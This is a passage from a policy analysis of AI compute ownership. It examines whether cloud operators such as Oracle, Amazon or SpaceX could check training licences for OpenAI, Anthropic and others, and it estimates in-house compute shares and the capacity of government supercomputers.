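While the contracts last, SpaceX has a strong financial reason not to turn Anthropic away. Three months at the original full price come to $3.75 billion, about half of the $7.56 billion that Gerut reports for SpaceX's AI segment in the third quarter of 2026. A refusal over a missing licence would put that income at risk. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and might welcome a delay to a rival's training run, but in 2026 it earned far more from renting compute to Anthropic than it could expect to gain from a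 delay. Given the shortage of compute, SpaceX may also have had other customers waiting, which would reduce the income it lost by refusing.

A takeover can shift compute in the opposite direction. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide chips to Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and to work with it on improving models. Cursor was then an outside customer, and SpaceX could have checked its licence. Later that year, SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion. Any compute Cursor used for training at Colossus became in-house when the sale closed, again with no change to the chips.

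### Microsoft and Amazon: in-house work of unknown size

Microsoft and Amazon run two of the world's largest clouds and, like Google, also train their own models, which Microsoft sells as MAI and Amazon as Nova. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for either effort but thinks both could have a lot, given the size of the parent companies.

Amazon's Trainium2 chips give a partial upper limit on the compute used for its own models. Anthropic probably used about 58 percent of these chips at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's power use. The rest, about 0.4 million H100e, went to Amazon's own models, its other products and all its other customers. The limit is partial because it leaves out Amazon's large number of Nvidia chips. There is no comparable evidence for Microsoft, because its own models share a fleet with OpenAI's and with thousands of other customers' work.

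Fleet data cannot show whether either company has already done a run large enough to need a licence. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs 38,000 H100e. That is just over 0.5% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned at the end of 2025, and far less than the error in estimates of their chip counts.

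## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that rent, and their plans for their own data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 97 percent of the rented compute in the estimate for the end of 2025. A scheme that relies on cloud companies therefore depends heavily on how these two developers get their chips, and both are gaining more control over their hardware. OpenAI designs sites that other companies build for it and is developing a campus of its own in Georgia. Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and paying contractors to house them. Neither company has said clearly whether it or an outside operator will run the machines at its newest sites from day to day.

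### OpenAI's suppliers and the first plan for Stargate

OpenAI's suppliers include Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The newsletter 42neurons puts the Oracle partnership at more than $300 billion over five years and CoreWeave's 2025 contracts with OpenAI at $22.4 billion.

OpenAI originally planned to own some of its data centers. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a joint venture with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank that aimed to invest $500 billion in US data centers. The partners wanted to build and jointly own 20 sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. If OpenAI had also run the machines there, it could have trained its largest models without an outside operator.

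The plan failed mainly because borrowing would have cost too much. OpenAI's staff scouted sites for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts each, and its executives discussed a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. But lenders would have charged OpenAI a large premium, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The lenders offered better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. Oracle and OpenAI then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts at several US sites and reportedly to share the risk of cost overruns.

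By spring 2026, OpenAI had in practice left the joint venture for separate deals with Oracle and others, and was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Microsoft took over the lease at a site in Narvik, Norway, and will rent the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI's trouble with lenders thus had the side effect of keeping cloud companies between the developer and the chips, which a licensing authority would welcome.

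At the main Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site had about 1.02 million H100e on 824 megawatts of IT power. That is well over half as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. In 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the site could perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than five times as many as xAI used for Grok 4. Oracle will also own the chips at a much larger site in New Mexico, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects will reach 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2028.

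### Sites that OpenAI designs

OpenAI wanted a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, to be the first data center it built itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site outright. After long negotiations, the two companies announced a compromise in January 2026. Each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers and power plants. SB Energy would build the campus and OpenAI would design it, including the cooling, power systems, server racks and connections between chips.

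Control over a cluster's design doesn't by itself let OpenAI start a training run without the operator's knowledge. But it may affect how much the operator can see, because the network's design determines where someone could measure its traffic.

The two Tom's Hardware articles differ on who will operate the Milam County site. One says OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate it, while the other says OpenAI will operate it on a long lease. They could both be correct if SB Energy runs the building and OpenAI runs the computers inside. In that case, no outside company could check a licence there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* uses announcements from 2025 to project that SoftBank will own the hardware, but ownership doesn't determine who will run it.

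OpenAI has also arranged more of its own chip supply. It agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips, signed a preliminary agreement with Broadcom for ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs, and reserved 750 megawatts of capacity from the chip maker Cerebras for inference. It isn't clear from these deals who will operate the hardware.

### New campuses in Ohio and Georgia

In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Pike County, Ohio. The first phase covers 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, and Nvidia has an option on another 3.75, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 megawatts should open in 2028 and that construction will continue through 2032. At Abilene's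 ratio of computing speed to power, those 800 megawatts would hold about 1 million H100e and the whole first phase about 5.3 million. Chips made in 2028 will probably deliver more computing speed per watt than Abilene's.

OpenAI says that SB Energy will "build, own, and operate the data center" and that OpenAI will be its customer. OpenAI may be renting a building rather than compute, because "operating a data center" can mean running only the building, its cooling and its power supply. Dina describes what Nvidia secured at the site as land, power and "shell capacity", meaning a building without computers. If OpenAI or a company working for it installs and runs the chips, SB Energy will be a landlord, and the campus will belong with the leased buildings that have no outside operator. If SB Energy or another cloud company runs the chips, that company will be in a position to check the licence.

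Some of the contracts for the site are not complete. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published a term sheet for public comment ahead of a definitive agreement with SB Energy. The term sheet names SB Energy as the developer of up to 17 data center buildings and OpenAI as the tenant. It lists "tenants" and "operators" separately among the parties it covers.

OpenAI's campus near Savannah, Georgia, moves the company closer to the original plan for Stargate. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* announced that the company was designing and developing the site, called Project Camellia, and contracting for 3.2 gigawatts of power between 2028 and 2032. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) contrasts this with leasing from a third-party operator. eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure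 Spending Surges* (2026) calls the campus the first data center whose design and development OpenAI will lead. OpenAI expects to spend more than $30 billion if it builds the whole campus, but BTW Media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus* reports that the company has not settled the financing, construction phases or operating model.

On November 5, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of power and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). The promise suggests that OpenAI still plans to own some data centers, and that its retreat from ownership, which looked final in the spring, seems to have been at most a postponement. OpenAI still has to raise the money and obtain local permission. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for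 2027* (2026) reports that the company was discussing lower expectations for its 2027 capacity after candidates who favour restrictions on data centers won in the November elections.

### Anthropic's cloud contracts

Anthropic's largest dedicated site is Amazon's Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the second most of any AI data center it tracks. If all the chips were Trainium2, that would equal about 780,000 H100e, up from 470,000 at the end of 2025. In April, Anthropic (2026) called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" while announcing a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027.

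Anthropic's draft prospectus of September 2026 lists the terms of its largest contracts. The figures in the table come from a Reuters report on the draft, published by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Planned spending | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It must pay the minimum regardless of use |
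| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It must pay the minimum regardless of use |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to correct |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Not given | Mostly only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not given | Not given |

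These amounts add up to the $518 billion in the headline. The first four make up 80 percent of it, which matches the share that Anthropic calls non-cancelable or payable whether or not it uses the capacity. Broadcom's leases make up 31 percent and cover equipment that Anthropic leases directly rather than through a cloud service. That is a large share for a company that rented essentially all of its compute from clouds at the end of 2025. By October, Anthropic had already enlarged some of its commitments, including the one to SpaceX.

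### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic calls its newer approach Anthropic Direct in its published prospectus. Global Data Center Hub describes Anthropic as leasing chips itself and putting them in dedicated facilities that others operate. Partners find the land and power, provide the building and manage the site, according to Forlini, and Anthropic's rent under a five-year lease totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

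The length of the lease suggests that much of this rent is for chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years. Anthropic secures the buildings first and typically chooses the chips 12 to 18 months before it needs them.

Rent of $125.2 billion over five years is about $25 billion a year. At August 2025 prices for long-term rentals, that would pay for 1.8 to 2.2 million H100e, compared with 1.19 million in Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. This estimate is very rough. It could be too low, because TPUs cost less than the Nvidia chips those prices are based on and a lease for chips alone might not cover electricity. It could also be too high, because rental prices rose in 2026.

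Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet started grew from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion by the end of June 2026. Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts Anthropic's data center leasing deals at $530 billion in October, though that figure may not cover the same contracts.

Some of this capacity will come from companies that exist to serve Anthropic. In August 2026, the Australian asset manager Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic. GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, and funds run by Macquarie will own it. The announcement gave no sites, capacity or budget (Dina, 2026). Anthropic also uses Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. According to Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers*, Fluidstack finances, builds and operates dedicated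 capacity for Anthropic, with projects in Texas and New York.

Accounts also differ on who will run Anthropic's sites. US News's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* reported in June that Anthropic planned to lease and operate its own data centers, and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over a gigawatt in total. According to the October prospectus, partners will manage the sites. Anthropic may have changed its plans over the summer, or the two accounts may describe different work, with a partner maintaining the site and Anthropic running the computers.

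### Chips that belong to investors

At some of these sites, the chips will belong to a financing vehicle rather than to Anthropic or the company that runs the building. The vehicle borrows money to buy Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses other companies' filings to trace one such vehicle, which has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. The news site Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, which seems to combine this deal with a similar $36 billion deal that is still preliminary.

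Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a deal of about the same size, for which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been finding lenders. The chips would reportedly go to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

Dina's article on Theseus cites a Bloomberg report that Google is backing the $35 billion loan. The evidence that Broadcom is backing it is better, because it comes from company filings. Google does support Anthropic's expansion by guaranteeing $44 billion of rent on data centers it will not own, and Anthropic leases TPU capacity under that arrangement.

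The guarantees explain how a young company can lease so much hardware. A guarantor such as Broadcom would learn if a payment was late, but the guarantee gives it no way to see what the hardware is doing, such as whether it is being used for a training run.

### Who could stop a run at Abilene and at an Anthropic Direct site

The next table shows who holds each layer of control at Abilene and at a typical Anthropic Direct site whose chips belong to a financing vehicle. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists the companies involved in the Abilene property. The entries on daily operation are inferences from the companies' roles.

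| Layer | Abilene | An Anthropic Direct site |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Crusoe, which built the site, and partners including Lancium and Blue Owl | A developer or landlord |
| Power | The grid and on-site gas | A dedicated supply, in some cases on-site gas |
| Chips | Oracle | The financing vehicle |
| Daily operation | Probably Oracle | A contractor such as Fluidstack, Anthropic, or both |
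| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who could check a licence? | Oracle | The contractor, if it runs the machines; otherwise nobody outside Anthropic |
| Who could stop one run? | Oracle or OpenAI | Anthropic, and the contractor if it runs the machines |

At Abilene, Oracle could carry out the whole check, from asking for the licence to cutting OpenAI off. At the Anthropic Direct site, a contractor that runs the machines could technically do the same, but it would be in a weaker position. Oracle sells access to its own chips and can withhold it, whereas Anthropic pays the contractor to run chips that Anthropic has leased from someone else. A law that covered only companies that sell compute might not apply to the contractor.

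The financing vehicle that owns the chips could do even less, because under the draft prospectus neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. It could cancel over a missing licence only if the lease or the law treated that as a default.

Anthropic also decides which jobs run on which chips. According to Forlini, the company has built its own software to distribute work among the Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips it uses at different suppliers. A supplier can measure activity on its own machines, but only Anthropic can see all the work at once.

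### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

Most of Anthropic's large suppliers own part of the company, so they lose money if its next model is late. Amazon had invested $8 billion by early 2026, added $5 billion in April and may add up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial targets, according to Augment Pulse. Microsoft is also an investor, and AMD has committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Forlini lists a further $42 billion in potential financing from Broadcom, which supplies the equipment Anthropic leases.

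The website The State of AI reports that Google holds about 14 percent of Anthropic, but doesn't say where the figure comes from. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic's Series H funding round. At that valuation, a 14 percent stake would be worth about $135 billion, more than Anthropic's total minimum payments to Google through 2033. If Google stopped a training run and Anthropic lost 5 percent of its value, Google's stake would lose almost $7 billion in value, whereas Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $3.8 billion a quarter.

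These investors have little formal control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. A company the founders own receives 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. The suppliers therefore could not order Anthropic to apply for a licence or to skip one, but they have a conflict of interest because of the money they stand to make.

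Some of OpenAI's suppliers have stakes in it, and OpenAI owns or can acquire stakes in others. Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders. Nvidia was reportedly moving toward a $30 billion investment in early 2026, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys AMD's chips. Nvidia and AMD don't normally run OpenAI's clusters, so these ties matter less for a licence check than Microsoft's stake. SB Energy is a more unusual case, because OpenAI owns part of the company that is to operate its Ohio campus. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and will be the only chip supplier for the first half of the site.

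Nvidia has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of any loss in the Ohio buildings' value if OpenAI defaults on the lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant at the same rent, then try to sell the site. Nvidia would pay only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. The guarantee might not help if SB Energy locked out a tenant that was still paying but had no licence.

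### Why a supplier might enforce the licence anyway

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have strong reasons to obey a licensing law despite their investments. If they knowingly hosted an illegal training run, they would risk fines and the loss of their many other business and government customers. Amazon's minimum income from Anthropic averages $11 billion a year, a small part of its total sales. As shareholders, the three companies would also lose money if a regulator caught Anthropic training without a licence.

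Minimum payments reduce the money a supplier loses by refusing an unlicensed run. If Google refuses to let Anthropic use its chips because Anthropic has no licence, Anthropic may still owe Google the minimum payment, depending on whether the refusal counts as a breach of contract. Microsoft's agreement, for example, lets Anthropic leave after a serious breach, so a licensing law should state that refusing an unlicensed run is not a breach.

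The argument is weaker for Oracle, whose contracts with OpenAI average about $60 billion a year, and weaker still for companies built around a single developer. Theseus will tailor each site to Anthropic's needs and has no other announced customer. If it turned Anthropic away, it would have to find a new tenant for those sites. It would probably find one while compute remains scarce, but its owners may not want to take that risk over a missing licence.

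## How the balance between renting and owning has changed since 2023

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the in-house share of the five developers' compute probably fell in 2025, from about 59 percent to 51 percent. That would mean the coverage gap narrowed that year, contrary to the common view that companies that develop models increasingly run the chips too. The evidence for 2023 is too weak to show whether the share was higher or lower than in 2024.

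### The in-house share at the end of each year

The table gives each developer's compute in millions of H100e. The figures for 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's figure for 2023, are medians from Epoch AI. The other 2023 figures are rough reconstructions, explained below.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | About 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
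| Google DeepMind | About 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| Meta's AI division | About 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Very little | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| All five | About 0.27 | 1.47 | 6.13 |
| In-house share | About 46% | 59% | 51% |
| Plausible range for the share | 33% to 71% | 49% to 70% | 42% to 60% |

The in-house share fell in 2025 because compute grew faster at the two developers that rent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute increased almost fivefold, while the other three developers' in-house compute increased about 3.6-fold. Like the 2025 estimate, the 2024 figure counts all of xAI's compute as in-house. If xAI rented all of the roughly 34,000 H100e it used outside Colossus in 2024, the share that year was 57 percent.

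The ranges for 2024 and 2025 are approximate 90 percent intervals that treat the errors in the five estimates as independent. The two ranges overlap a good deal. If the errors were also independent between the two years, the chance that the share really fell would be about 85 percent.

The chance that the in-house share really fell depends partly on the method used to estimate OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's estimates from power capacity and from cloud spending nearly agree for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the estimate is 386,000 H100e from power capacity and 506,000 from spending. With the spending figures, the estimated in-house share falls only from 55 to 51 percent, and the chance of a real fall is about 65 percent.

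The figures for Google and Meta are a bigger weakness. Google disclosed how it split its compute between cloud and internal uses for 2025 but not for 2024. For 2024, Epoch used its 2025 range for DeepMind's share of Google's compute, widened to between 25 and 75 percent. It calls the result "a fairly unprincipled guess". If Google moved a lot of compute to DeepMind during 2025, the series would not show it. The five developers' in-house share in 2024 would be 55 percent if DeepMind had 30 percent of Google's working chips, and 63 percent if it had 60 percent.

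Meta's 2024 figure has a firmer minimum, the 100,000 H100s in its cluster for frontier models. Epoch assumes that the AI division used 45 percent of Meta's working chips in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. The overall in-house share in 2024 would have been only 51 percent if the combined compute of DeepMind and Meta's AI division was almost 40 percent lower than Epoch estimates. That is possible, given how wide the ranges are.

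### Reconstructing 2023

This estimate of Google's and Meta's fleets at the end of 2023 uses Epoch AI's quarterly table of chip sales. It assumes that chips take one quarter to install, so it counts only those sold by the end of September. By then Google had received about 123,000 H100e of TPUs, and Nvidia had sold about 780,000 H100e of chips, excluding those made for the Chinese market. Analysts' estimates for 2024 put Google's share of Nvidia's sales at 8 percent and Meta's at 11 percent. Applying those shares, with a small adjustment for the discount that large buyers get, adds about 65,000 H100e to Google's fleet and gives Meta about 90,000. Applying the 2024 guesses for each AI division's share of its company's fleet then gives 83,000 H100e for DeepMind and 40,000 for Meta's AI division.

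Anthropic's figure is estimated from its spending, which was $433 million in 2023 and about $2.5 billion in 2024. If spending grew steadily between those totals, it was running at about $0.9 billion a year at the end of 2023. At $2.50 to $3 per H100e-hour, that would have been enough to rent 35,000 to 42,000 H100e. xAI was founded in 2023 and had no large data center of its own until September 2024.

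The in-house share is sensitive to these assumptions. If Google and Meta had already installed every chip they had bought, it would be 58 percent at the end of 2023 instead of 46. Counting the TPUs that Google received before late 2022, which the table omits, would raise it further. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's sales are especially uncertain before 2024.

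When xAI opened Colossus in 2024, it became the only major independent developer to own most of the compute it used. The other four developers' in-house share fell from 53 percent at the end of 2024 to 45 percent a year later. The claim of growing vertical integration fits xAI well in that period, but not the five developers as a group.

The record for the largest AI data center doesn't show a steady move in-house either. Epoch AI lists a Google site as the largest in August 2024, followed by Colossus 1 and then, in June 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta sites have held the record since. Epoch's list can mislead anyone studying the trend because it names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in 2024, when xAI was using it.

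### Why the hyperscalers' share could rise at the same time

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. This rise reflects more concentrated ownership, which is different from vertical integration.

The hyperscalers' share of all chips and the in-house share of frontier compute probably moved in opposite directions in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic rented so much more from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, the hyperscalers' share rises and the in-house share falls, while xAI buying the same chips for Colossus has the opposite effect. Only purchases by a hyperscaler for its own AI division, such as Meta's, raise both.

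Some of the rise in the hyperscalers' share may come from gaps in the data. Epoch has tracked Google's TPUs only since about the start of 2023, so its early figures omit older ones. Its sales table totals about 2.5 million H100e by March 2024. If Google had another 100,000 H100e of older TPUs then, the hyperscalers' share would have been about 64.5 percent instead of 63. By the end of 2025, the world total was so large that the same omission would barely change the share.

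### The case for owning

A developer that rents pays for the cloud company's profit as well as its costs. A GB200 chip, with its share of the rack and networking, typically costs less than $50,000, according to Epoch AI. In August 2025 the price on a three-year rental was about $3.30 an hour, or $29,000 a year. The purchase price equals about 21 months of rent, and five years of rent at that rate would cost almost three times as much as buying the chip. But the rent also covers the building, electricity, maintenance and interest, so owning saves much less than that difference. A developer that buys its own chips might also miss the 5 to 10 percent discount that hyperscalers get on servers.

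Custom chips save more money, as TPUs do for Google, but they cost so much to develop that they make sense only for a company that will use very large numbers of them. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch says that even Google could not get enough TPUs and had to fill its data centers with Nvidia chips as well.

A developer can also get some of this benefit by buying chips that another company designed. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for Google's TPUv7 in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch converts to roughly 600,000 chips. That is about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

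As compute has grown scarce, assured supply has become a stronger reason to own it. When a contract ends, a cloud company can give the capacity to another customer or keep it for its own models. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that used to lease all their compute and resell it are having trouble finding enough, so some have begun to buy chips. Anthropic plans to lease chips directly for a similar reason. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that the company has been in early talks to rent up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a data center developer, as part of a major effort to rely less on cloud companies.

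### The case for renting

Owning compute requires a lot of money upfront. The 110,000 GB200s in the first phase of Colossus 2 would have cost about $5.5 billion at $50,000 each, excluding buildings and power. Google spent about $90 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2025, and Microsoft spent about $110 billion. OpenAI's cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion, and it had already moved away from owning the Stargate sites because of lenders' terms.

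The hyperscalers can borrow more cheaply, but their funds are limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund further growth from savings, lenders or investors. Renting could then become more expensive too, because cloud companies would have to pass their higher financing costs on to customers.

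A renter can also get compute sooner if someone else has already installed it. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran short of capacity in early 2026 and began counting use during peak hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100e that were already running.

Anthropic probably paid a high price for that speed. Its first contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month for an estimated 520,000 H100e. At August 2025 prices, plus 30 percent to account for the increase in early 2026, the same compute would have cost $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion a month. The premium is therefore around half a billion dollars a month, though the number of chips is uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that Anthropic gains $1.3 billion from opening its data centers a month early,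 which helps explain why the company accepted these terms.

A developer that can build as quickly as xAI did may not need to rent, and installing chips in a finished building can take only weeks. Renting is faster mainly when the developer has no site with power, or when the supplier has spare chips.

Flexibility, meaning the ability to move to better chips as they appear, is the weakest of the common arguments for renting, at least for the largest developers. Cloud contracts for AI compute typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis, and most of Anthropic's planned spending is on terms it can't easily leave. The computing power that a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30 percent a year, so three years into a contract, a new chip offers about 2.2 times as much for the same money.

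Google and Meta mostly own their compute because they have the cash and can use spare chips in their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic grew too fast to pay for data centers from their income. They will probably run more compute themselves as they get better access to capital, and their recent plans suggest this.

### Growth expected in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold during the year, and the world's about threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts were that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, up from 1.9 for OpenAI and about 1.4 for Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore grow faster than fourfold. Its compute spending has been increasing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for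 OpenAI, according to You.

These rates allow a rough projection of the in-house share. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each grow fourfold, and that DeepMind and Meta's in-house compute grow threefold, in line with the world total. Suppose also that Meta rents 0.67 million H100e under its existing contracts, and that SpaceX keeps 0.7 million for itself. The in-house share at the end of 2026 would then be

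(4.75 + 2.72 + 0.70) / 20.6 ≈ 40%

The in-house share would be 46 percent if DeepMind and Meta also grew fourfold. It would be about the same if they grew threefold but Anthropic itself ran the 1.4 million H100e of TPUs planned for the year. So whether the share keeps falling depends heavily on who operates Anthropic's new chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. Epoch estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Before then, they would have to either slow down or get the whole industry to build faster. Building faster would require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from a base of perhaps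 $1 trillion.

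## Government-owned supercomputers and national AI compute

At least one government owns a machine large enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a common regulatory threshold. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could finish such a run in about 11 weeks if it did no other work. No government machine whose chips are publicly known could repeat xAI's Grok 4 run in three months, but a machine announced by the US Department of Energy would be large enough to do so. When a government trains models on machines it runs itself, there is no commercial operator to check a licence.

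### How far the public share has fallen

Governments used to own most of the world's known AI supercomputers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) traced the change with a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system of its time. According to Epoch AI, they found candidates by running automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" and using a language model to pick out the systems named in the articles. They added entries from existing lists, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand.

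A system counted as public if a government body or university owned it, and as private if a company did. Jointly owned systems and private projects with more than a quarter of their funding from a government counted as mixed. The public share of total performance fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent.

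Over these years, the computing power of public systems grew about 1.8-fold annually, while that of private systems grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. Summit, the Energy Department machine that led the field in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, the private system that led in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion and was more than 50 times as fast.

The 15 percent probably overstates governments' share of all AI compute. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues think it covers government systems much better than private ones, because governments publish more about their projects. If it included every public system, the true public share in early 2025 would have been

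0.15 × (0.10 to 0.20) ≈ 1.5 to 3 percent

If it included only half of them, the share would have been 3 to 6 percent. The direction of the trend is much more certain than the exact share.

The US systems in the dataset came to 850,000 H100e, about three-quarters of the total, so the total was about 1.1 million H100e and the public systems had roughly 170,000. At that size, the public systems of all countries together would have needed about 100 days to repeat Grok 4's training run.

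Epoch AI has since retired the dataset in favour of one that tracks individual data centers, and it doesn't seem to have published a newer public share. If public and private systems had kept growing at their earlier rates, the public share on this measure would be about 8 percent at the end of 2026. Traditional supercomputing seems to have slowed. The November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centers taking up the new hardware.

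### What governments own and run

The TOP500 is a poor guide to which governments could train a large model. It ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need and AI training does not. China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, led the November list with 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan came second. LineShine's score doesn't measure its speed in the 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic used for AI.

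The table lists large public systems in the US and Europe whose AI performance is known or can be estimated. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. The Lux figures use specifications from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the system. The figures for Equinox and Solstice assume that each Blackwell chip is as fast as a GB200. The last column assumes that the whole machine works on one training run, in 16-bit arithmetic at 34 percent utilisation.

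| System | Chips | H100e | Owner | Operator | Share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US (working) | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | Energy Department | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 2.5% | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| JUPITER, Germany (working) | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | EuroHPC, a European public body, and the Jülich center | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | 1.4% | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
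| Alps, Switzerland (working) | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 | ETH Domain, a group of federal institutions | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 0.6% | 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Lux, US (working) | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | Energy Department, with AMD as co-investor | Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility | 0.6% | 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Equinox, US (due in 2026) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,000 | Unclear; a public-private partnership | Unclear; the site is Argonne National Laboratory | 1.5% | 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
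| Solstice, US (announced) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250,000 | Unclear; a public-private partnership | Unclear; the site is Argonne National Laboratory | 15% | 6.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| ELBJUWEL, Germany (planned in 2025) | Unknown | 25,000 | A public research center in Dresden | Probably the same center | 1.4% | 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

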